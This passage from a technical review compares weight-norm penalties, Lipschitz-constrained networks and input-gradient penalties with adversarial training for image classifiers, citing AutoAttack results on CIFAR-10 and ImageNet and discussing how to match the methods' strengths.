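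Researchers would ideally penalise the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, but computing it is NP-hard even for two layers, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. Most methods instead use the product of the layers' norms, which is a loose upper bound. Liang and Huang (2020) prove in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* that the norms of all the layers can be arbitrarily large while the network's Lipschitz constant is zero. For example, suppose the first layer multiplies a single input by a large positive number M and applies a rectifier, and the second multiplies the result by −M and applies another rectifier. The second rectifier only ever receives zero or a negative number, so the output is always zero, however large M is.

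They also prove that if any two examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a network with an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant can classify every example correctly under any perturbation of size ε, because its steep parts can lie in the gaps between classes. Large layer norms therefore need not make a network steep, and even when they do, the steep parts need not be near the data.

A small product of norms, by contrast, does guarantee a small slope everywhere, but shrinking the weights also shrinks the gap between the logits.

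### Norm penalties under AutoAttack

In the most direct test, Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF), each without a penalty and with each of four methods at four strengths. One method was plain weight decay. Another was singular value clipping, which lowers any of a layer's singular values above a threshold to that threshold. The other two were versions of their own "norm decay", which adds a matrix norm of every convolutional and fully connected layer to the loss.

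One of those versions uses the layer's max norm, which is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output. If no input to the layer changes by more than ε, no output changes by more than ε times this norm. For a linear classifier with one score, this is the L1 penalty that survived in the hundred-coordinate example. If weight decay failed only because it doesn't match the attacker's per-pixel budget, this penalty should work in deep networks too.

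AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every penalised network to almost zero at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. To see any differences, Liang and Huang lowered the budget to 1/255, a single step on the pixel scale. The table gives robust accuracy at that budget, in per cent, with each method at its strongest setting. The last column gives the best result among all sixteen penalised networks of that architecture.

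| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Singular value clipping | Norm decay, max norm | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

At full strength, every penalty in the table made every network less robust, and so did the other version of norm decay. The strongest weight decay served its usual purpose of improving accuracy on new data, raising clean accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points in all four networks, but it lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 12 points.

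At milder settings the results are mixed. Clipping at 1.5 raised the ResNet from 37.0% to 43.2% but lowered the VGG from 60.2% to 54.1%. Liang and Huang give one figure per setting with no measure of spread, and the best of sixteen results on test data will look good partly by luck, so the gains in the last column are weak evidence. The full-strength results are harder to dismiss because all sixteen are losses.

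The explanation is less certain than the result. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights has to give up smoothness near the images to stay accurate, but they did not measure the slopes to test this. Batch normalisation is another possible explanation. Networks like ResNet-18 normally apply it after each convolution, so a penalty on the convolutions would alter the learning dynamics more than the function the network computes.

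Singular value clipping is closely related to Yoshida and Miyato's spectral-norm penalty, since both act on a layer's largest stretch factors. Roth and colleagues tested a spectral penalty on other networks with a weaker, gradient-based attack and reached much the same conclusion.

### Weight norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang trained their four architectures with PGD adversarial training and two variants of it, ALP and TRADES, and computed the max norm of every layer. The adversarially trained networks had norms comparable to those of ordinary networks or larger, and markedly larger in the ResNet and the SENet. If small weights made networks robust, one would expect the adversarially trained networks to have smaller norms.

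Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same with a different norm in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels, and it gives upper limits on the gap between training and test performance. Their limit for adversarial training grows with the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer), so they measured that product in 88 VGG-family networks that they trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It was consistently larger in the adversarially trained networks, which used a budget of 8/255.

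They also tested whether more weight decay would close the gap, raising it from 0.001 to 0.009 during adversarial training. The smallest product of layer norms they reached was 6.01 × 10¹², at a weight decay of 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for ordinary training. This ratio of about three is spread over sixteen layers, so it amounts to less than 10% per layer. At 0.009 the network did no better than chance, with 90% error on ten classes. Because of rescaling and batch normalisation, neither set of norm measurements shows how sharply the networks' outputs change with their inputs, but they do show that robustness does not require small weight norms.

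Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small norms cannot fit the perturbed training images, which would force training toward larger weights. Their upper bound on the error rate cannot settle this, because it exceeds 10⁹ for these networks and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

### Weight decay as an aid to adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. A VGG-19 trained by Xiao and colleagues misclassified 0.02% of attacked training images but 58.92% of attacked test images. Methods that narrow this gap, such as weight decay, can improve robust accuracy on new images even if they give no protection on their own.

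Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, studied the effect in a large residual network on CIFAR-10, with seven-step PGD training at 8/255. With weak weight decay, robust accuracy on held-out images rose and then fell again late in training. Strong weight decay prevented the fall but left the network unable to fit the training data. No fixed value avoided both problems, so they let the strength vary. At each update t they set

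λₜ = r · ‖∇L‖ / ‖θ‖,

where ∇L is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the weights θ, and r is a constant. This keeps the pull of the penalty at a fixed fraction of the pull of the loss. It adds almost no computation, since training needs the gradient anyway.

Adaptive weight decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.19% to 50.03% and clean accuracy from 84.31% to 87.08%, compared with the best fixed value found. The norm of the weights fell from 35.58 to 7.11. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 22.53% to 27.15%. These gains are useful, but all the networks had adversarial training, so the experiment gives no evidence that adaptive weight decay would protect an ordinary network. The drop in weight norm may also be a by-product of better optimisation rather than the cause of the improvement.

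The same confusion affects the deep-network part of Galloway and colleagues' case for weight decay. They compared CNN-L2, a four-layer network with 184,800 parameters, with the much larger network that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. But according to their description of the training, CNN-L2 also underwent PGD training for the last 200 of its 250 epochs (passes through the data). The comparison is therefore between two adversarially trained networks that differ in depth, size and label smoothing as well as weight decay.

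CNN-L2 did better than the larger network under some conditions. Under per-pixel attacks, it did so only at budgets above 40/255, five times the usual size. Under random pixel swapping, it was ahead once about 11% of pixels were swapped, and at 26% its accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 31.7% for the larger network. However, random swapping tests tolerance to noise more than resistance to attack. An attack that picks the most damaging 1% of pixel values succeeded at nearly the same rate against both networks (26.9% and 28.4%).

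The effect of weight decay can be isolated by comparing CNN-L2 with the same small network without it. Weight decay added between 3 and 6 percentage points of accuracy at most budgets below 16/255. Above that, where accuracy was already down to about 15%, it lowered accuracy slightly. Ghiasi and colleagues later found a gain of the same order, also on top of adversarial training.

Anyone comparing a penalty with adversarial training should therefore tune the weight decay in both arms. *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows how much is at stake. With everything else fixed, raising weight decay from 0.0003 to 0.0005 lifted accuracy under 20-step PGD from 48.28% to 54.14%, and at 0.0007 it was back at 49.69%. A difference of five points between two training methods could come entirely from a poor choice of this one setting. (Whether weight decay changes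 how well features transfer to new tasks is a separate question.)

### Hard constraints on the whole network

Controlling layer norms can make a network robust if the norms are under a hard constraint and the architecture makes their product a tight bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. This is not strictly a penalty, because it adds no term to the loss. But it also requires no search for adversarial inputs, so it is evidence against the view that only adversarial training produces robustness.

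The usual construction makes every weight matrix orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1, and no layer can shrink a direction that another layer then stretches. Ordinary rectifiers would break this property by setting negative activations to zero, so designers replace them with functions that discard nothing, such as GroupSort, which sorts the activations within small groups. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) explains that the gradient in such networks has length 1 almost everywhere, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants becomes a meaningful certificate. The weights stay orthogonal during training because the network computes them from unconstrained parameters through a differentiable formula, which adds little computation.

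The certificate is the earlier guarantee g/K, where g is the correct logit's lead and K is the Lipschitz constant of that lead. If the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of 1 under the Euclidean norm, K is at most √2, because the most damaging change lowers the correct logit and raises a rival by the same amount. No perturbation shorter than

g/√2

can change the decision. A lead of 0.5 guarantees the answer within a radius of 0.35. One forward pass is enough to obtain g, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain in a tutorial on ten years of such networks. The guarantee holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. The share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a radius of at least ε is its certified accuracy, and it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. AutoAttack gives an upper bound, so a certified 40% and a measured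 40% are not the same achievement.

The constraint also fixes the overall scale, so training can't lower the loss by inflating the logits. Weight decay doesn't prevent this, which makes it useless for robustness. In a linear classifier with ‖w‖ = 1, the score is exactly the distance to the decision boundary, so a loss that rewards larger margins rewards moving the boundary away from the images.

Does the constraint itself rule out high accuracy? Liang and Huang argue that it can, with the example of fitting the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1, where the slope reaches 4 and no function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can follow. That example is about matching values, and a classifier only needs the right sign. For two classes A and B whose examples are all more than 2ε apart, consider the function

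(distance from x to the nearest example of B − distance from x to the nearest example of A) / 2.

Each distance changes by at most 1 per unit of movement, so the function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. It exceeds ε at every example of A and is below −ε at every example of B, so it classifies all of them correctly under any perturbation of size ε. Liang and Huang themselves cite measurements showing that the classes in CIFAR-10 are separated by much more than the usual perturbation budgets. A function with a small Lipschitz constant can therefore fit the data robustly, but this does not establish that training a network of practical size will produce one that also works on new images.

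In practice, constraining the norms of layers has greatly reduced clean accuracy. Liang and Huang downloaded the best CIFAR-10 network from a 2019 project that built convolutions out of orthogonal blocks. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%, about 20 points below an ordinary network's. Under AutoAttack at 8/255 its accuracy fell to 8.4%, while the best adversarially trained networks of the time reached 59.5%. They note that the new layers change the architecture as well as the norms, so it is unclear which change produced the little robustness the network had.

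However, the comparison is harsher on the network than it looks, because the network's guarantee is for changes of a given Euclidean length, while the attack is bounded per pixel. The hundred-coordinate example had the same mismatch. A change of 8/255 in each of 3,072 pixel values has a Euclidean length of 1.74, and the correct logit would need a lead of 2.46 to certify robustness to changes of that length.

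Recent work has concentrated on applying Lipschitz constraints to large networks. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) constrains the Lipschitz constant of the whole network through semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices. This problem grows too large for big networks, so the method breaks it into layer-by-layer constraints and projects them onto random low-dimensional spaces. The paper reports competitive accuracy and much tighter bounds on datasets up to ImageNet.

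Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, keep the orthogonal layers but train them with updates that stay within the set of orthogonal matrices, so they don't need to enforce the constraint separately. They also replace convolutions with shifts of parts of the feature map, which mix information between neighbouring positions. This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks, and they report the best certified results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

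A budget of 1 is still modest. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, it covers every perturbation of up to about 0.66/255 per pixel, roughly a sixth of the common 4/255. It also covers much larger changes to a few pixels, so neither budget contains the other. Certified networks have improved greatly since 2019, but these results do not show that they match adversarial training at the per-pixel budgets used in most comparisons. A certificate also does not show which features a network uses, although researchers have looked for signs of this in the saliency maps of Lipschitz-constrained networks.

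There are softer versions of the constraint as well. Khan and colleagues leave the architecture alone and penalise stretching near the training images. For each image x they draw a neighbour x′ by adding random noise, and add to the loss the amount by which

‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖² exceeds K² · ‖x′ − x‖²,

where φ(x) is the network's representation of the image and K is the Lipschitz constant they want. On MNIST the penalised network, combined with a classifier that compares each image with one learned prototype per class, kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.20. All the networks without the penalty collapsed. Khan and colleagues stress that this robustness is empirical, since a sample of neighbours proves nothing about the rest, and all three of their attacks follow gradients, so the result needs a check with AutoAttack.

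Sampling random neighbours is also an inefficient way to find steep directions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Suppose a network stretches one direction 28-fold and does not respond to changes in the other 783. The average squared stretch of a random perturbation is then 28²/784 = 1, the same as for a network that leaves the length of every perturbation unchanged. An attacker who follows the gradient still gets the full factor of 28. A penalty on the input gradient measures this steepness directly.

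## Input-gradient penalties and the robustness they reach

Input-gradient penalties come much closer to the robustness of adversarial training than weight penalties do. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained the same ImageNet network with an input-gradient penalty and with adversarial training. Under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalised network classified 51.58% of test images correctly and the adversarially trained one 56.12%. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results, probably because they differed in budget, attacks and activation functions.

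### Double backpropagation

The penalty is a norm of the input gradient g = ∇ₓL, so each update of the weights needs the derivative of a derivative. Double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data, works in four steps:

1. A forward pass computes the loss L on a batch of images.
2. A backward pass carries derivatives from the loss back to the pixels, which gives g. The software records the operations of this pass as well as those of the forward pass.
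3. The training code multiplies the norm of g by the penalty's strength and adds the result to the loss.
4. A second backward pass differentiates the sum with respect to the weights θ. To get from the norm of g to the weights, it runs back through the recorded operations of both earlier passes.

If the penalty is the L1 norm, the last step computes

∇_θ ‖g‖₁ = ∇_θ (s · ∇ₓL), with s = sign(g) held fixed.

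This is a vector multiplied by a matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of a pixel value and a weight. The ImageNet network has about 88 million weights and 150,528 pixel values as input, so the matrix would have about 13 trillion entries. Double backpropagation computes the product without forming the matrix.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network per batch for ordinary training, five for the penalty and eight for adversarial training with three-step PGD. Each attack step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes two more. The measured times were 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per batch, respectively, so the penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training. The saving depends on the number of attack steps. By the same count, the seven-step training of Mądry and colleagues takes sixteen passes, and one-step adversarial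 training takes four, one fewer than the penalty.

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second-order part of the calculation. They compute g, scale it to a direction d of length 1, and treat d as a constant. They then penalise

((L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h)²,

where h is a small step, 0.01 in their experiments. As h shrinks, the fraction approaches g·d, which is the Euclidean norm of g. Both losses come from ordinary forward passes, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to train the weights. This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks.

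For attacks with a per-pixel budget, they use d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of pixel values. The fraction then approaches ‖g‖₁/√N, and its square approaches the squared L1 norm divided by N. N is 3,072 on CIFAR-10, so anyone who reuses a published λ should check whether the code multiplies the penalty by N.

The finite difference also includes some curvature. To second order, the fraction equals ‖g‖₂ + (h/2)·dᵀHd, where H is the input Hessian. Finlay and Oberman count this as an advantage, because robustness also requires the slope to stay small away from the image. But the step is very short. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the per-pixel version changes each value by about 0.05/255, less than a hundredth of the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

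### Results before AutoAttack

In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed double backpropagation as a defence, penalising the squared Euclidean norm of g. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that Ross and Doshi-Velez did not connect it with training on adversarial examples. Two years later, Finlay and Oberman described the evidence for such penalties as mixed and said that none had yet competed with multi-step adversarial training.

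Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared gradient penalties with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using small networks of six convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalisation and a rectifier. They trained many copies with different methods and strengths, including gradient penalties, one-step attacks and seven-step PGD, and attacked them all with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range, about 1.3/255. The curves for gradient penalties and adversarial training nearly coincided. Networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, however they were trained. Penalising the L1 norm gave almost the same results as penalising the Euclidean norm, because the two norms were nearly proportional in these networks. A penalty on the gradients of differences between logits gave a worse trade-off at high strengths.

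Other attacks reportedly gave essentially the same results. The match between the two methods is therefore good evidence for small budgets, but it cannot show what happens at 8/255. In the later ImageNet experiment, the two methods also differed by only 0.42 percentage points at 1/255.

Finlay and Oberman tested larger budgets on CIFAR-10 using a residual network with ReLU activations. They attacked 1,000 images with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the LogBarrier attack, which uses information about the decision boundary, and the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients. For each image they kept the smallest successful perturbation. PGD found it for most images, but another attack found it for a significant share, so PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. The table gives their results as percentage accuracy.

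| Training | Clean | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.06 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.22 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.15 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.82 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.10 |

They concluded that the penalty was competitive, with adversarial training about 5% ahead. That holds against the network trained at 2/255, although this network also had higher clean accuracy than the penalised one. Compared with the network trained at 8/255, the penalised network was 12.7 points less accurate under attacks of that size and 7.3 points more accurate on clean images. The figures show that a penalty gives a rectifier network substantial robustness in less than half the training time, but not that it matches adversarial training.

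The penalty did better under Euclidean attacks. At λ = 1, the average distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the network trained adversarially at 8/255. But that network had trained against per-pixel attacks, whereas the penalty matched the Euclidean test, and its clean accuracy was four points higher.

On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman had no adversarially trained network for comparison. Under a per-pixel attack, their most robust network had the correct label among its top five predictions for 47.21% of images at 2/255 and 4.07% at 8/255. They trained it with a Euclidean penalty, so a penalty matched to that attack might have done better.

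Input-gradient penalties ignore the curvature of the loss, which two other methods of the period addressed. CURE (2018) penalises that curvature. Qin and colleagues proposed local linearity regularisation (LLR) in 2019. It penalises the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation near the image. Finding that gap takes a search, so LLR is not an explicit penalty. All of this work predates AutoAttack, so its original robustness figures come from less standardised tests.

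### The ImageNet comparison of 2024

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used Swin-B, a vision transformer. Such networks divide an image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others. Both arms started from the same kind of ordinary pretrained network and trained for 100 epochs with a recipe that had produced the best adversarially trained ImageNet networks of the time. The penalised arm saw only clean images and minimised

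0.8 · L(θ, x, y) + 1.2 · ε · ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖₁,

with ε = 4/255. The norm is not squared. The first-order expansion of the adversarial loss puts equal weight on the loss and on ε‖g‖₁, so the penalty here is one and a half times as strong as the expansion implies. The adversarial arm used three-step PGD at 4/255.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
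| Penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack in per cent. At 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was 4.54 points at 4/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255. The last two gaps might have been larger if the adversarially trained model had been trained at a smaller budget.

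At larger budgets, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 100-step PGD, which takes less computation than AutoAttack. The gap between the two networks' accuracies widened with the budget but stayed below ten points up to 32/255. Both accuracies fell smoothly toward zero, as they should when the attack gets stronger.

Because the penalty shrinks gradients, the result needs checking for gradient masking. The paper's measurements on an ordinary ResNet-50 include an example of masking. Ten-step PGD failed on 0.25% of test images, where the average L1 norm of the gradient was 0.03, compared with about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

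The penalised Swin-B passed several such checks. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02%, and adding two further attacks raised it by 0.08%. The penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, and 54% when the same attack was run on it directly. If its gradients had been misleading, the transferred examples might well have lowered its accuracy more than the direct ones.

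One-step adversarial training takes even fewer passes than the gradient penalty, but in the same Swin-B setting it broke down partway through training. At epoch 57, the network had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack it had trained on and 9.78% against 100-step PGD. Just before the breakdown, it was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised network, which trained for all 100 epochs without a similar failure.

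*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) provides some outside evidence. It tested a Swin-B released by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues on 1,000 ImageNet images and found 79.1% accuracy on clean images and 53.1% under AutoAttack. This does not cleanly confirm the 51.58%, because how the network was trained is not clear from its label, and the group had also experimented with a variant that penalises gradients at adversarial inputs. With 1,000 images, chance could also move the figure by about three points either way. Another robust Swin-B in the same evaluation, from 2022, scored 38.8%. Differences between training recipes can thus be several times larger than the gap between penalty and adversarial training, so it matters that the 2024 comparison used nearly the same recipe for both.

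Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10 with a small residual network. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 77.74% with the penalty and 69.81% with adversarial training. The 2.45-point gap in robust accuracy is less informative than the ImageNet result because the adversarial training baseline looks weak. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list 84.62% clean and 55.27% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training of a larger network on the same data. Size explains part of this difference, but a clean accuracy below 70% suggests that the baseline was also poorly tuned.

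### Why rectifiers make the penalty hard to train

Penalties of almost the same form had done worse in earlier work, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the activation function was the reason. Swin-B uses GELU, a smooth function similar to the rectifier (ReLU) but with a rounded corner. To test this, they took a pretrained ResNet-50 and replaced its rectifiers with GELU in one copy and with SiLU, another smooth function, in a second. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained all the networks for three epochs, including the one that kept its rectifiers. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, either with the penalty or with three-step adversarial training. They kept batch normalisation frozen throughout so that it could not affect the comparison.

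| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial, clean | Adversarial, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the input-gradient penalty and by one point with adversarial training. With either smooth activation function, the penalty came within three points of adversarial training's robust accuracy and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

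A single hidden unit shows where the difficulty comes from. Let the output be v·φ(wx + b), where φ is the activation function. Its slope with respect to the input x is

v · w · φ′(wx + b).

If φ is a rectifier, φ′ is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Lowering the bias b far enough would switch the unit off and reduce the slope from v·w to zero. But the derivative of the slope with respect to b is zero everywhere except at the switching point, where it does not exist, so gradient descent on the slope never changes b. It can only shrink v and w, which also weakens the signal the classifier uses. With GELU, φ′ changes gradually, so the derivative with respect to b is generally not zero, and training can flatten the function by moving units to where φ is flatter.

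In a deep rectifier network, changing the weights also switches units on and off, and each switch makes the input gradient jump. A step that should lower the penalty can therefore raise it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues give this explanation, arguing that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the norm of the input gradient because that gradient is not differentiable.

The penalised ReLU network had only 16.94% accuracy on clean images, which suggests that optimisation failed. A steep rise in loss just past the boundary of a linear region is a less likely explanation, because that alone would produce a network that classifies clean images well but fails under attack.

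Some ReLU networks have been trained successfully with gradient penalties. On CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did this and tested at a small budget, while Finlay and Oberman used finite differences instead of double backpropagation. The ResNet-50 failure occurred with a strong penalty on ImageNet and one training recipe. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that even smooth networks broke down at the necessary penalty strength with a non-adaptive optimiser, which applies the same learning rate to every weight, or with too high an initial learning rate. Adding a gradient penalty to a standard ReLU recipe may therefore give a poor result that has little to do with what the penalty could achieve.

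### What the remaining gap may consist of

Too weak a penalty does not explain the gap to adversarial training on Swin-B. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowered the weight of the ordinary loss from 0.8 to 0.6, robust accuracy rose to 52.48%, still 3.64 points below adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

A better explanation is that the penalty controls the slope at the clean image, whereas adversarial training also lowers the loss farther away. At the clean images, the two networks had almost the same slope and curvature. The average Euclidean norm of the gradient was 0.31 in both, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. The average spectral norm of the input Hessian was 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training.

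The difference appeared when they moved 1,000 images step by step toward adversarial examples. The slope rose in both networks, but faster in the penalised one, which also had much higher curvature a short distance from the image. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss very close to the clean image but the lower loss further out, which is consistent with the gap growing as the perturbation budget increases.

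They also measured how far the loss departs from a straight line without using an attack. They perturbed an image in two random ways, picked a random point on the line between the two results, and compared the loss there with the value predicted by linear interpolation. The average squared error was 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ with the penalty and 8.2 × 10⁻⁶ with adversarial training. A few extreme images can dominate such averages, but on a logarithmic scale the penalised network's typical error was still about 1.7 times that of the adversarially trained network.

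Networks with similar average norms can also differ in how much those norms vary across images. The standard deviation of the gradient norm was 0.67 in the penalised network and 0.44 in the adversarially trained one. For the Hessian norm, the standard deviations were 3.25 and 1.71, respectively. The penalised network therefore probably has more images around which the loss is unusually steep or curved, and those are the easiest to attack.

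Some of the penalty's effect may also be wasted on images the network misclassifies. The adversarially trained network nearly always has large gradients on the clean images it misclassifies, while the penalised network has small gradients on many of the clean images it misclassifies. A misclassified image counts as an error with or without an attack, so flattening the loss around it cannot raise robust accuracy. It is unclear whether this flattening harms the network's performance on the images it gets right.

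Overfitting could also explain the gap, because a network may have small input gradients at the training images but large ones at new images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient norms fell on training images and rose on test images as training went on. But they also saw this under adversarial training, so overfitting explains the gap only if it is worse under the penalty.

If the problem lies away from the clean image, penalising the gradient at perturbed images should help. Training the penalised Swin-B for ten more epochs with random noise added to the images raised its robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. A network trained with adversarial perturbations instead of random noise reached 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training alone. But this network started from the adversarially trained one and trained for only one more epoch, so the result shows that a gradient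 penalty can be added to adversarial training, but not that it can close the gap without it.

### Penalties applied layer by layer

More recent proposals apply gradient or Jacobian penalties inside the network. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, adds up, over all layers and units,

φ′(zᵢ)² · ‖Wᵢ‖²,

where zᵢ is the input to unit i's activation function and Wᵢ is the list of weights feeding the unit. For each layer, this is the sum of squared entries of the layer's own Jacobian. In a rectifier network it amounts to weight decay on the units that are active for the current input. A forward pass provides everything the formula needs, so training requires no double backpropagation.

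Martnishn compared the penalty with five alternatives in 960 training runs on small fully connected networks. Average accuracy was 76.70% with the penalty, 76.36% with an input-gradient penalty, and 76.27% with no penalty. None of the runs included an adversarial attack, and Martnishn warns against extending the findings to adversarial perturbations. Martnishn also argues that an input-gradient penalty misses layers that amplify a signal if later layers reduce it. That may matter for training, but, as with large layer norms, amplification that later layers cancel does not help an attacker.

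*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) penalises the angle between a layer's activations and the gradient of the loss with respect to them. Applied at the input, the penalty turns the gradient g toward the image. To first order, however, the worst perturbation of size ε raises the loss by ε‖g‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, regardless of the direction of g. Alignment therefore protects the network only if the norm also shrinks or the attacker is restricted to other directions.

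They report that their method outperforms adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Under APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, the penalised network had 57.82% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 42.52%. Under a targeted version of the same attack, which pushes each image toward a chosen wrong class, the penalised network had 19.35% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 28.04%. A network is only as robust as its result under the most damaging attack, so these results contradict the claim.

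The AutoAttack results of Lin and colleagues cannot be right either. They report that an undefended network has 86.34% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 0.12% under APGD alone. AutoAttack includes APGD, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher at the same budget.

### Current adversarially trained networks

How close a penalty comes to adversarial training depends on which adversarially trained network it is compared with. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet networks range from 26% to 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. One near the top, a Swin-L (a larger version of Swin-B) that uses the MeanSparse technique, has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy.

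Among networks closer to Swin-B in size, the best robust accuracy has hardly risen since 2024. Huang and colleagues combined adversarial training with four million synthetic images and features from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Their two networks reached 56.42% and 55.53% at 4/255. The adversarially trained network that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used, with 56.12%, is therefore still a demanding comparison for its size. Their best purely penalised network is about four points below the better of Huang and colleagues' two networks.

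On CIFAR-10 the gap is much larger. The best network of Huang and colleagues had 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 39.60% for the small penalised network. But theirs was a vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images, and extra data of this kind accounts for much of the recent progress. In their comparisons, one convolutional network reached 55.27% with plain adversarial training and no synthetic images, while a shallower network of the same family reached 67.31% with 20 million synthetic images and twelve times as many epochs. Penalised networks could be trained on the same images, so a comparison in which only the adversarially trained network has them measures the effect of the data as well as the method.

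## Setting the two methods to equal strength

The perturbation budget ε sets the strength of adversarial training, and the penalty's weight sets the strength of the input-gradient penalty. Almost every property of the trained network changes with strength, so comparing the methods at arbitrary settings mixes the effect of the method with the effect of its strength. An experimenter can avoid this by choosing one measurable property, tuning both methods until they are equal on it, and comparing the other properties.

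### What to match

The choice of quantity decides which claim the comparison can test.

| Matched quantity | Held fixed | Left free | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order coefficient | the training objective, apart from the remainder R | accuracy, robustness and slopes after training | whether the first-order expansion is good enough at budget ε |
| Clean accuracy | performance on unperturbed images | robust accuracy, slopes, features | whether a penalty gives as much robustness for the same loss of accuracy |
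| Robust accuracy | resistance to one attack at one budget | clean accuracy, resistance at other budgets, features | whether equally robust networks have the same features |
| Mean gradient norm | average slope at clean images | spread of slopes, curvature, slopes further away | whether adversarial training changes features beyond this kind of smoothing |
| Compute | training time | everything else | which method makes better use of a given amount of computation |
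| Whole accuracy-robustness curve | no single setting | the preferred point on the curve | whether any strength of this penalty does what adversarial training does |

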